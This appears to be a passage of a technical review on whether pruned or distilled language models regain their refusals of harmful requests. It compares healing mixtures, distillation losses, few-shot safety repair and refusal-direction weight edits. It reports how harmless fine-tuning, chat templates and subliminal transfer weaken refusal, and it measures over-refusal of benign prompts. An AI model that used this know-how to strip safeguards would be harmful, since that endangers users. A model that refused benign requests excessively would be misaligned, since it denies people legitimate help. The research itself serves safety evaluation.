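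In Qwen, healing also restored the original model's excessive caution. The unpruned model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of benign ones. After uniform healing, the pruned model refused 59% of benign prompts at one million tokens and 52% at 4.48 million. The harmless half of the safety pool probably did little to prevent this, because ordinary Alpaca instructions rarely sound dangerous, while XSTest's benign prompts are written to sound dangerous. Healing a model on its own replies is likely to restore faults such as over-refusal as well as its refusals of unsafe prompts.

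The planned mixture for Qwen contained no safety data, and the healed model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of benign ones. With the damage-proportional mixture, these rates were 68% and 9%. Its safety share was roughly 5% if we apply its rule to the damage on the test prompts, although the researchers used separate prompts to set the real shares. With the third mixture, which had 17% safety data, the rates were 99% and 59%. Both rates rose with the safety share, as we'd expect if the safety data drives them, but the mixtures differed in their other pools too, and no run removed the safety pool while keeping the rest in proportion.

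SmolLM2 showed a similar change under the capped plan. It refused 43% of unsafe prompts and 8% of benign ones, compared with 75% and 21% after uniform healing. Dhoka and colleagues do not report how much safety data that mixture contained. Llama's lower refusal rates under the two plans are harder to interpret, because those runs also trained different weights. The planner also used Llama scores computed before the researchers fixed the refusal matcher, which had missed curly apostrophes.

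### Why the balanced score barely moves

Dhoka and colleagues scored safety as the average of refusing unsafe prompts and answering benign ones. For Qwen before pruning, and after healing without safety data, this gives

$$B_{\text{full}} = \frac{0.97 + 0.49}{2} = 0.73, \qquad B_{\text{healed}} = \frac{0.50 + 0.94}{2} = 0.72.$$

The healed model refuses only about half as many unsafe prompts as the original, yet its retention is $0.72/0.73 = 0.99$ because a gain of 45 points on benign prompts nearly offsets the loss of 47 points on unsafe ones. Uniform healing restored nearly all the refusals of unsafe prompts, but its retention is lower, at 0.96, because the model also refused more benign prompts.

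Correcting for chance doesn't help. The refusal gap was 0.46 in the original model and 0.44 in the healed one, so 96% of it remains. Neither measure shows how readily the model refuses. Dhoka and colleagues warn about this and recommend always reporting the two rates.

The planner also used the score to divide the healing tokens among the data pools. If the other pools alone could return Qwen's balanced score almost to its original level, safety data would have seemed a poor use of the token budget, which is probably why the plan left it out. If the planner had separately been required to meet a minimum refusal rate for unsafe prompts, it would have had to include some safety data.

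The run without safety data is the best evidence that healing can repair part of refusal indirectly. Qwen's refusal gap rose from about 0.17 after pruning to 0.44 after healing, although none of the healing tokens came from the safety pool. General repair seems to have restored most of the model's ability to distinguish unsafe prompts from benign ones, but not its former readiness to refuse. This fits the evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. However, the result comes from a single model, and the other pools might have contained a few refusals, since the original Qwen wrote their replies too.

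The experiments also did not assess whether the unrefused replies gave real help, so it is unclear how dangerous they are. This matters more after healing because the model has regained much of its fluency. The tests used 100 unsafe prompts in plain English and no jailbreaks, so a healed model could refuse these prompts at its old rate and still be easier to attack. The significance tests covered average retention and the weakest ability, but not refusal by itself. With 100 prompts, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, which is much smaller than the changes in Qwen but larger than many of the other differences in the table.

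### Refusal recovers faster than mathematics

The abilities lost to pruning came back at very different speeds. The next table gives the share of each that the model had after pruning, after uniform healing on one million tokens, and after uniform healing on 4.48 million. For refusal, it gives the share of the original refusal gap, calculated from rounded scores and accurate to about 0.05.

| Model | Function calling | Mathematics | Refusal gap |
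|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.07, 0.38, 0.58 | 0.39, 1.10, 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00, 0.54, 0.62 | 0.00, 0.21, 0.29 | 0.37, 0.87, 1.00 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05, 0.93, 0.77 | 0.06, 0.15, 0.34 | 0.29, 1.12, 0.91 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.04, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.02, 0.21, 0.37 | 0.64, 0.90, 0.95 |

Function-calling scores rose from near zero to at least 0.88 in three of the models after one million tokens of fine-tuning. Mathematics was the weakest ability after every run in the main comparison, even though its training examples came from the training half of GSM8K, the same dataset as the test. Training on similar problems was therefore not enough to restore it quickly. A function call follows a fixed format and a refusal usually starts with a stock phrase, so a model can relearn either from a few hundred examples. In mathematics, the deleted layers may have performed computations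 that a short run cannot restore.

Some of this recovery may be new learning. Llama's structured-output score reached 1.49 times the original after uniform healing and 2.02 times after damage-proportional healing, because the model learned a format during healing that it had handled badly before pruning. Its refusal gap was also slightly above the original. We can't tell from the scores alone whether healing restored the old refusal behaviour or taught the model a new one from the safety pool. The difference could matter for jailbreaks, since a newly learned refusal might cover only requests that resemble the training examples.

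More training mainly helped mathematics, whose retention rose in all four models between one million and 4.48 million tokens. Refusal had little room left to improve, and in SmolLM2 the calculated refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 75% to 67%, while function calling fell from 0.93 to 0.77. Even so, the longer uniform run was never significantly worse than a planned mixture on the two overall measures, average retention and the weakest ability. A developer would have done at least as well using the planning tokens for healing instead.

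### Which weights to train

Dhoka and colleagues also tried training every weight in the last three remaining layers, instead of adapters throughout the model. With the uniform mixture and one million tokens, average retention (counting anything above 1 as 1) was almost the same in Llama, at 0.83 compared with 0.82 for adapters. In the other three models, it was between 0.05 and 0.18 lower than with adapters.

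The position of the cuts may explain why Llama was the exception. It lost layers 12 and 13, so its last three remaining layers are 11, 14 and 15, which include the layers on both sides of the gap. Each of the other models had a second, lower gap that was not next to any of the trained layers. Qwen's last three remaining layers, for example, are 22, 23 and 27, far above the gap left by layers 13 to 16. This would fit the view of Gromov and colleagues that healing mainly repairs the point where the cut was made. But repairing the edges is evidently not all that matters, because Dhoka and colleagues also tried adapters on only the layers next to each gap, and this was not the best option in any of the four models.

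In every model, short trial runs of 300,000 tokens identified whether it was better to train the last three layers or adapters throughout. These runs take little compute, but the researchers chose by total retention across all six abilities. They note that the best choice differed between abilities, so the weights that suit mathematics may not be best for refusal. In Llama, the planned runs trained the last three layers and gave 65% to 67% refusal of unsafe prompts, compared with 89% for uniform healing with adapters throughout. Both the data and the trained weights changed, so either could explain the difference. Recording the two refusal rates in a trial run for each set of weights would show which was responsible, with little extra compute.

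### Choosing recovery data by damage

Methods that select recovery data usually aim to get more ability from fewer examples. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *PASER*, group instructions by meaning and give more of the training budget to the groups where the pruned model has changed most. For group $k$, the damage is

$$D_k = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\frac{1}{T_r}\sum_{t=1}^{T_r}\mathrm{JSD}\big(p^{\text{pruned}}_{t},\; p^{\text{full}}_{t}\big)\right],$$

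where the average runs over the example replies $r$ in the group, $T_r$ is the number of tokens in a reply, and $p_t$ is the set of probabilities that each model gives for token $t$. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With a total budget of $n$ examples, the group receives

$$n_k = \left\lfloor n\,\frac{D_k}{\sum_j D_j}\right\rfloor.$$

Within each group, the method prefers examples with high divergence relative to the compute needed to train on them. It also leaves out examples that seem to conflict with those already chosen.

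The approach works well on the abilities that He and colleagues tested. They narrowed Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 25%, which lowered its average on seven commonsense tests from 70.1% to 63.5%. Training on selected Alpaca examples brought the average back to 69.8%, compared with 67.8% for training on all of Alpaca. In Llama-2-7B, training on the full dataset appeared to do severe harm, lowering the commonsense average from 57.8% to 35.6% and raising perplexity from 20 to 736. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's MMLU results, where training on the full dataset raised the score of a model pruned in the same way from 25.4% to 36.3%.

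Their evaluations cover perplexity, commonsense reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and code, but not refusal. The Llama-3 experiment was a missed opportunity to test refusal, because it fine-tuned a pruned chat model on mostly harmless instructions. This fine-tuning might have weakened the model's refusals while its commonsense score returned almost to normal, and none of the reported scores would have shown it.

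Adding harmful prompts to the collection would let the method detect damage to refusal. Without them, the formula has no group of refusals to assign a budget to, however badly pruning has damaged refusal. The divergence is also never negative, so lost refusals of unsafe prompts and lost refusals of benign prompts both add to the total instead of cancelling as they do in the balanced score. But a pruned model that refuses fewer harmless requests than the original would then count as damaged, and training on the original's replies could bring the over-refusal back. Dhoka and colleagues borrowed the idea of allocating data by damage but measured damage with test scores, which is why their version gave safety so little data.

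### Pruning before instruction training

An earlier experiment, by Xu and colleagues in 2024, compared pruning before fine-tuning with pruning after it. They set half of the weights of the pretrained Llama-2-7B to zero and then fine-tuned it on the Tülu 2 instruction mixture. They also fine-tuned the model first and pruned it afterwards. They used four weight-pruning methods, each in two versions, giving eight pairs of models. The table shows the range across the eight models in each group.

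| Measure | Fine-tuned, not pruned | Pruned, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench) | 5.93 | 5.03–5.25 | 2.14–4.12 |
| MMLU | 48.8% | 38.1–41.5% | 28.2–39.6% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 57.7% | 35.5–42.0% | 29.7–57.5% |
| Toxic continuations (ToxiGen) | 0.10% | 0.05–0.10% | 0.05–0.75% |

Fine-tuning after pruning gave better conversation and higher MMLU scores in all eight pairs. Truthfulness was higher in four pairs and lower in the other four, and all eight models fine-tuned after pruning stayed at least 15 points below the unpruned one. These models produced less toxic text overall but gave more stereotyped answers on multiple-choice tests of social bias. Xu and colleagues suggest that instruction training itself has both effects, since they saw the same pattern when they compared unpruned models before and after that training.

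Neither toxicity nor truthfulness is a good measure of refusal. Toxicity was so close to zero before pruning that the test could hardly have shown an improvement, and a model can answer factual questions truthfully while helping with a crime. The experiment also differs from layer pruning because it removed individual weights and left every layer in place. Still, it shows that fine-tuning a damaged model can greatly improve its conversation without similarly improving other qualities people expect from a chat model.

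A developer who has the pretrained model and its post-training data could delete layers before running the full post-training, including refusal training, so the model would learn to refuse at its final depth. Most people who prune a released chat model don't have that data, so they have to recover its refusals from the model itself.

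## What distillation from the unpruned model restores

The original chat model still refuses harmful requests, so it can serve as the teacher in distillation, with the pruned model as the student. Whether distillation restores refusals depends mainly on the training prompts. There is little direct evidence. Dhoka and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on answers written by the unpruned ones, and one benchmark gives a combined safety score for a distilled model that had lost half its layers. The other experiments that measure refusal after distillation did not remove any layers.

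### Three ways to copy a teacher

The simplest form of distillation uses text alone. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student trains on those answers as it would on any fine-tuning data. If $D$ is the set of prompts, $p$ the teacher's probabilities and $q$ the student's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

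At each position the student sees only the token that the teacher chose, and not how likely the alternatives were.

Matching token probabilities supplies that information. Both models read the same prompt and the same partial answer, and the loss compares their whole distributions over the next token, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)=\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)},$$

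where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Training lowers the average of this quantity over positions and prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply to a harmful prompt can open in only two ways. The teacher gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the helpful opening 0.1, while the pruned student gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.4)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.6)\approx 0.55$, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. On a harmless prompt, both models might already give the refusal 0.01. The divergence there is zero, so that position teaches the student nothing.

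Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives the reverse divergence, which is about 0.75 in the same example. The forward divergence mostly penalises a student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while the reverse mostly penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Reverse divergence therefore tends to push a student towards one clear kind of answer, such as a refusal.

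The partial answers can come from a fixed dataset or, in on-policy training, from the student itself. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a reason to prefer the student's own text after layer removal. They used block influence to choose four of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to delete, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.1% to 49.0%. Given 64 attempts at each problem, though, the pruned model solved 91.2% of the problems at least once. It could still produce correct solutions, but they had become less probable, and small errors in ranking the next token had built up as the model generated text. Refusals might also survive pruning but become less probable, though they did not test for this.

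After pruning removed about a quarter of the parameters, on-policy distillation from the unpruned model restored about two-thirds of that model's average score for mathematics, code and open-ended writing. This was 1.6 to 4.4 times the score from ordinary fine-tuning, training on teacher-written answers or matching probabilities on fixed text. Leaving mathematics or code prompts out of the training set sharply reduced recovery of the missing skill, even with the same teacher. None of these tests measures refusal, but a training set without harmful prompts leaves out refusal in the same way.

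A student can also match the teacher's hidden states. Depth pruning makes this easy because the residual stream keeps its size. If the student's layer $l$ was layer $m(l)$ in the original, a simple loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{l}\left\lVert h^{\text{student}}_{l,t}-h^{\text{teacher}}_{m(l),t}\right\rVert^2\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $h$ the residual stream. This loss weighs an error by its size and not by its effect on the answer. If the student falls 10 units short along the refusal direction and is also wrong by 30 units at right angles to it, the refusal error supplies 100 of the 1,000 units of squared loss.

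All three losses are averages over $D$. If $D$ contains no harmful prompts, the teacher hardly ever refuses in the training data, and any change in the student's refusal behaviour is a side effect of training on harmless prompts.

Including harmful prompts may not give refusal much weight either, because refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Once a student has started to comply, a teacher given the same opening may well continue it, so most of the correction comes at the start. In a reply of 200 tokens, the first five are one-fortieth of the positions in the average. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in pruned students that got stuck repeating themselves. Divergence from the teacher was about 35 times lower on repeated text than on ordinary tokens, because the teacher also predicted more repetition. Using harmful prompts with short replies would be one way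 to avoid both problems.

### Distillation on harmless tasks

Distillation on harmless prompts can make an unpruned chat model less safe. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small chat models from larger ones: Llama-3.2-3B from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B from Gemma-2-9B, and Qwen2.5-3B from Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts came from Dolly, which contains 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. They trained only low-rank adapters, using a loss that gave equal weight to imitating the reference answer and matching the larger model's token probabilities.

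The researchers also varied the prompt template, the fixed formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. One group of students trained with the model's usual chat template, and another trained on the same content as plain text. The table gives the attack success rate on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Every test used the chat template.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with chat template |
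|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Training with the chat template made every safety result worse than training on plain text did. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that repeated training on harmless chats weakens a learned link between the template and refusal. They advise training on plain text and deploying with the chat template, although training on plain text lost much of the gain in following instructions. Gemma's score for matching reference answers rose from 22.4 to 30.2 after training with the template, but only to 23.6 after training on plain text.

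They identify the student's template as the main cause, but their control fits better with the increase coming from a match between the student's and teacher's templates. Attack success rose sharply when the templates matched, but stayed within about 2.3 points of the starting model's in both families they tested when only the student or only the teacher used the chat template. Llama's HarmBench rate rose to 29.8% when both used plain text, compared with 13.4% when only the student used the chat template. Some of these differences may be noise, since training Llama on an equal mixture of the two formats gave a lower HarmBench rate (23.1%) than either format alone.

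The teacher's probabilities did not consistently improve safety. Fine-tuning with the chat template on the reference answers alone gave HarmBench rates of 22.5% for Llama, 13.3% for Gemma and 31.9% for Qwen. Adding an aligned teacher worsened the rates for Llama and Gemma and improved Qwen's by about one point. Harmless prompts don't call for refusal, so the teacher's probabilities on them contain little about refusal for the student to copy.

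Distillation with the chat template rotated the refusal direction, so that its cosine similarity to the original was 0.53 to 0.75. Distillation on plain text kept the similarity at 0.97 or higher. The Llama student trained on plain text kept a similarity of 0.97 and the full separation between harmful and harmless prompts along that direction, but its HarmBench rate more than doubled. As in Chhabra and Khalili's weight-pruning experiments, a well-preserved refusal direction did not guarantee that the model would refuse as often as before.

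These students were intact before distillation, so it could only preserve or weaken their refusals. In a pruned student, which is already damaged, general repair might restore some refusals while training on harmless data weakens others. It is still unknown which effect is larger, and the answer may depend on the template and on who wrote the training answers.

### Distillation with harmful prompts

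Refusal transfers readily when the teacher refuses in the training data. In Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, the teacher is a copy of the student with the refusal direction added to its residual stream at one layer, which makes it refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike. The method has three steps:

- The teacher writes refusals to harmless instructions, and a vote over all positions picks the 50 tokens whose probability the added direction raises most.
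- The student writes eight replies to each of 100 harmful prompts.
- Training applies the reverse divergence to those replies, but counts only the 50 selected tokens, so that the rest of the vocabulary is largely left alone.

Averaged over seven sets of harmful requests, attack success fell from 4.6% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 2.9% to 0.9% in Qwen3-4B, from 5.3% to 4.1% in Llama-3.2-3B, and from 3.8% to 3.5% in Llama-3-8B. Average scores on five capability tests changed by less than one point in each model. The experiment shows that a little training can strengthen refusal, but because all four models already refused well, it doesn't show that training can restore refusal damaged by pruning. The seven safety sets contain only harmful requests, so they can't measure over-refusal, which a teacher that refuses everything could easily teach.

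The restricted loss may limit that risk. A full divergence is smallest when student and teacher agree, but the term $q\log(q/p)$ for a single token is smallest at $q=p/e$, about 37% of the teacher's probability. Because the loss as written leaves the other tokens out of the sum, it draws the student only part of the way towards a teacher that always refuses.

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, study a case closer to that of a pruned model, because they repair real damage and use an earlier version of the same model as the teacher. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on a mixture of a useful task, such as writing database queries, and 1,500 harmful examples. Attack success rose to between 60% and 65%. They then trained each model to match two fixed teachers, the original chat model on harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model,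 which had the new skill, on task prompts. The loss compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for the teacher's most likely tokens and grouped the rest together.

With the models' usual chat template, attack success fell to 2.1–2.4% in Llama, 6.6–11.1% in Qwen and 5.1–5.6% in Gemma, compared with 1.7%, 9.3% and 2.4% in the original models. Accuracy on database queries stayed close to its level before the repair. The method needed little data. For Llama, 250 harmful and 1,250 task examples reduced attack success from 62.1% to 2.4%, while 256 of each reduced it to 17.6%. Despite the name, the published algorithm computes its loss on stored examples and never has the student generate its own replies.

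When Guo and colleagues replaced the chat template with a minimal one, the attack success rate against the repaired Llama rose from 2.4% to 19.7%. The rate against the undamaged Llama was 18.6% in that format, so the student had copied its teacher's weakness almost exactly. Distillation from an original model should not be expected to produce a safer model than the original.

A pruned model would need only one teacher, because the unpruned model has both the skills and the refusals. The same loss could be used on ordinary and harmful prompts together. But neither SafeSteer nor the two-teacher method removed any layers. Guo and colleagues repaired a model whose original circuitry was all present and only slightly altered. A student with missing layers may have to rebuild refusal from different components, which could take more data or make the refusals less robust.

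Training on safety-related data also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that student models became less safe after training on a teacher's answers, although the training was meant to prevent jailbreaks. The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, had a jailbreak success rate of only 3.1%. Proposed explanations include the students amplifying small faults in the teacher and losing their earlier alignment. A pruned model that learns from its unpruned original avoids the switch to an unrelated teacher, but it could still inherit the original's faults.

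### Whether harmless answers can carry refusal

Refusal might also pass from teacher to student through subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether a loss of refusal transfers this way. They weakened refusal in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by subtracting the refusal direction as each model ran, and collected its answers to harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned unweakened copies of the same model on those answers.

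The students lost refusals too. When the teachers were at their weakest, 33% of the Llama student's replies to harmful requests and 60% of the Qwen student's were unsafe, compared with 2% and 6% for control students trained on the normal teacher's answers. The Llama student's refusals held up until its teacher was badly compromised, while the Qwen student's declined steadily. The experiment has no control teacher perturbed along a random direction, so some of the effect could come from a general change in the teacher's writing. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate.

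The control students are more relevant to pruning than the weakened ones. They trained on harmless chat answers written by their own original model, and their unsafe rates rose by only one or two points. Budathoki and colleagues measured a much larger loss of safety when the answers came from a reference dataset and the probabilities from a larger model. The prompts, training and tests all differed, but the contrast suggests that a model's own answers may be a safer source of harmless healing data than text from elsewhere.

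In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found that a related effect can cross between model families. They trained versions of Qwen3-32B to accept or avoid harm in workplace dilemmas, then distilled students only on these teachers' correct answers to science and reasoning questions. Students from the Qwen2.5 and Granite families avoided harm in 59% and 52% of test dilemmas after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, and in 31% and 28% after learning from the harm-accepting one. The two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at about 2% of token positions. Leaving those positions out of the loss shrank the gap between students by 29% in Qwen and 59% in Granite.

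The effect also appeared when students wrote the text themselves and the teacher only supplied probabilities. It did not extend reliably to refusal, as Tang and Yen found no consistent ordering of their students on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench. Their teachers had not differed significantly on those tests, however, so the work shows that harmless answers can transmit a disposition about harm but does not test whether they can transmit refusal.

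A pruned student shares most of its weights with its teacher, and earlier work suggests that subliminal transfer is strongest between closely related models. Training the student on harmless answers from the unpruned model could therefore plausibly restore some refusal, but nobody seems to have tested this. In all the results on refusal so far, a student that could refuse became less likely to do so after learning from a teacher that had lost refusal, which may be easier than restoring refusal to a student that has lost it.

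One of the healing runs described earlier offers only weak support for the idea that the unpruned model's answers transmit refusal. Qwen2.5-1.5B, healed without the safety pool on answers written by the unpruned model, refused only 50% of unsafe prompts, compared with 97% before pruning. It distinguished unsafe prompts from benign ones almost as well as the original, but general repair of the network would explain that equally well. An experiment could test the two explanations by healing two copies of the same pruned model on the same harmless prompts, one with answers from the original model and the other with answers from a version of the original with refusal erased. If both copies recovered the same refusal rate, the answers would not be transmitting refusal.

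### How developers order pruning and safety training

Large developers can avoid the problem by pruning before safety training. NVIDIA's Minitron method prunes a model and then distils it from the unpruned one. For its depth-pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B, NVIDIA removed half of the layers as one contiguous block, choosing the block whose removal reduced accuracy least. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA distilled the pruned model on about 94 billion tokens and then aligned it through fine-tuning on mathematics and code, instruction tuning, and preference training. The public checkpoint predates those alignment stages.

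The public checkpoint was distilled on about 94,000 times as many tokens as a standard healing run by Dhoka and colleagues used, but it kept only 49% of the original's accuracy on GSM8K and 34% on a coding test. NVIDIA reports strong performance only after the later stages, so the finished model's abilities, and presumably its refusals, come from more than distillation.

Meta used a similar order for its Llama 3.2 1B and 3B models. It pruned Llama 3.1 8B, used token probabilities from larger Llama models as training targets, and then ran several rounds of fine-tuning and preference training to make the chat versions. Llama-3.2-3B, a student in two of the experiments above, was therefore itself pruned, but it learned to refuse afterwards.

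This order makes a before-and-after test of refusal irrelevant, because the pruned model has not yet learned to refuse. The industry's main examples therefore provide little evidence about restoring refusal in a chat model that is pruned after it has learned to refuse. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) includes the Minitron work among evaluations that mostly measure language modelling and factual recall.

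Their own benchmark, which covers weight pruning, quantization and distillation, does measure safety. Its safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and avoidance of exaggerated caution. Each figure below is a percentage of the uncompressed model's score. The label 2:4 means pruning zeroes two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that graphics processors can exploit.

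| Original model | Compression | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wanda, 50% of weights | 83.7 | 40.2 | 100.7 |
| | Wanda, 2:4 | 61.1 | 30.7 | 95.7 |
| | AWQ, 4-bit quantization | 99.8 | 87.4 | 98.0 |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit quantization | 99.9 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| | Minitron, half the layers | 92.3 | 47.0 | 86.4 |
| | Minitron, narrower layers | 95.1 | 61.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wanda, 50% of weights | 90.4 | 79.2 | 76.7 |
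| | Wanda, 2:4 | 82.8 | 50.5 | 89.3 |
| | AWQ, 4-bit quantization | 99.0 | 95.4 | 93.1 |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit quantization | 99.1 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| | Low-Rank Clone, distilled | 91.9 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

Across 17 combinations of method and model, safety had almost no rank correlation with retained performance ($-0.04$). Qwen compressed with GPTQ kept 99% of its knowledge and reasoning scores but 87% of its safety score. The distilled Low-Rank Clone had the lowest safety figure while keeping 92% of its knowledge score. Some of the high safety figures probably reflect broken models. Llama pruned with Wanda at 2:4 sparsity kept nearly all of its safety score but less than a third of its reasoning score, which is consistent with the harmless gibberish that Xu and colleagues found.

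The Minitron figures do not show that distillation weakened refusal. Von Rad and colleagues generally use instruction-tuned models as the baseline, but the public depth-pruned checkpoint had not been through NVIDIA's alignment stages. It may have scored below the baseline because it had never learned to refuse properly. Its score of 86% is also surprisingly high for a model without that training. One component of the score rewards answering harmless prompts, which a model can do without safety training, and the automatic jailbreak judge matched a human's judgement on only eight of 13 sampled replies.

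## Repairs and training aimed at refusal itself

Ten training examples can be enough to make a damaged chat model refuse harmful requests again, and some repairs edit the weights without any training. Researchers have tested these methods on models damaged by fine-tuning, weight pruning or running fewer loops. These models keep all their layers, so a repair can work by strengthening a refusal mechanism that the damage weakened. Depth pruning removes whole layers and may have removed part of that mechanism with them.

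### A few safety examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. Attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, fell to 0%. After they fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, it rose to between 60% and 86%.

Training on ten safety examples brought it back to 0% in both model families. For models fine-tuned on 5,000 Alpaca instructions, 50 safety examples were enough. The repair made five passes over its examples in batches of eight, so ten examples meant about ten weight updates. The two-teacher distillation described earlier used 250 harmful prompts, but it repaired damage from harmful training data.

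The repair usually did little harm to the models' abilities. In the eight models repaired after 5,000 instructions, MMLU scores rose by between 0.4 and 4.3 points. But accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell by 11 points in one model and 13 in another. Guo, Chen and colleagues report no refusal rate for harmless prompts, so some of the repaired models may refuse too many of them.

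The wording of the safety examples may not matter much. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) repaired models trained on 100 harmful examples, using a single safety example for each repair. Attack success varied by only one or two percentage points depending on which model wrote the example. A developer might therefore not need the unpruned model to write the refusals.

Guo, Chen and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning suppresses refusal without erasing it. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model to recognise harmful requests, so it must still have that ability. They also converted the residual stream at each layer into token scores, just before the first word of the reply. In the damaged model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and further.

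Their third argument is that starting the reply with "I'm sorry" restored many refusals without changing any weights. In Llama, this lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% after the smaller dose of safety training, and from 59.6% to 2.1% after the larger one. However, Qi and colleagues found that a refusal opening had a similar effect on the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had never had safety training. The restored refusals therefore aren't enough to establish that the effects of safety training survived. A better test would use the same ten examples to train a model that never learned to refuse. If that model learned to refuse equally fast, the repair could be new learning.

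Guo, Chen and colleagues also copied the original model's residual stream into the damaged one. Copying it after the final layer restored 96.9% of the lost margin between refusal and compliance, which they take as evidence that the final layer controls the switch between the two. But only a rescaling step and the conversion to token scores follow that layer, so copying the stream there would restore nearly all of the lost margin wherever the damage was.

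*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) also argues that the original safety behaviour can still be recovered after fine-tuning. By the third step of its repair of Qwen2.5-7B, the model's losses on individual harmful examples had a correlation of 0.996 with the original model's, compared with only 0.460 on ordinary instructions. A high correlation means that the same examples have relatively high losses in both models, though the size of those losses can still differ.

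Deleting layers could shift the balance between refusing and complying, or it could remove a layer that connects recognising harm to refusing. In the first case, the remaining layers can still recognise harm and produce a refusal, so a few examples might restore the balance. Qwen2.5-1.5B appeared to be in this state after Dhoka and colleagues healed it without safety data. In the second case, the model would have to build a new connection. Ten examples might teach it only a crude rule, such as refusing any prompt that mentions a weapon, and it would then comply with reworded harmful requests and refuse harmless ones.

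Severe damage to a model's general abilities does not necessarily prevent the repair. One of the Llama models that recovered after 50 examples had an MMLU score of 27.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Still, nobody seems to have tried repairing a depth-pruned model with so few examples.

Training on harmless data after the repair can undo it. Low-rank adapters, which are common in healing, delay this effect. After training on 100 Alpaca instructions, the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 2.4% with adapters and 75.4% with full fine-tuning. After 5,000, the rates were 44.8% and 71.2%. A developer who heals a pruned model on thousands of harmless instructions should therefore mix safety examples throughout the run or add them at the end.

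### Editing weights along the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili propose a repair that needs no training, called Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction, or AIRD. They take the refusal direction $r$ from the unpruned model and go to the layer it came from. In the pruned copy of that layer, they change the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in attention and one in the MLP:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W.$$

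For an input $z$, the matrix used to write $Wz$ and now writes

$$W'z = Wz + \alpha\,(r^{\top}Wz)\,r.$$

The edit multiplies the part of the output along $r$ by $1+\alpha\lVert r\rVert^2$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Chhabra and Khalili set $\alpha$ to 0.01 for the MLP and 0.02 for attention. For a hypothetical $r$ of length 10, the MLP's contribution along $r$ would double.

Doubling helps most when the layer pushes harmful and harmless prompts in opposite directions along $r$. For example, if the layer adds 3 units on a harmful prompt and −1 on a harmless one, the edited layer adds 6 and −2, which moves the harmful prompt further towards refusal and the harmless one further away from it. If the layer originally adds 3 and 2, the edited layer adds 6 and 4, so the harmless prompt also moves further towards refusal.

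The table gives attack success on 100 AdvBench requests before the edit, followed by the relative change. The Wanda models are those compared earlier, calibrated on either refusals or Alpaca.

| Model | Pruning | Plain requests | Change | With adversarial suffix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
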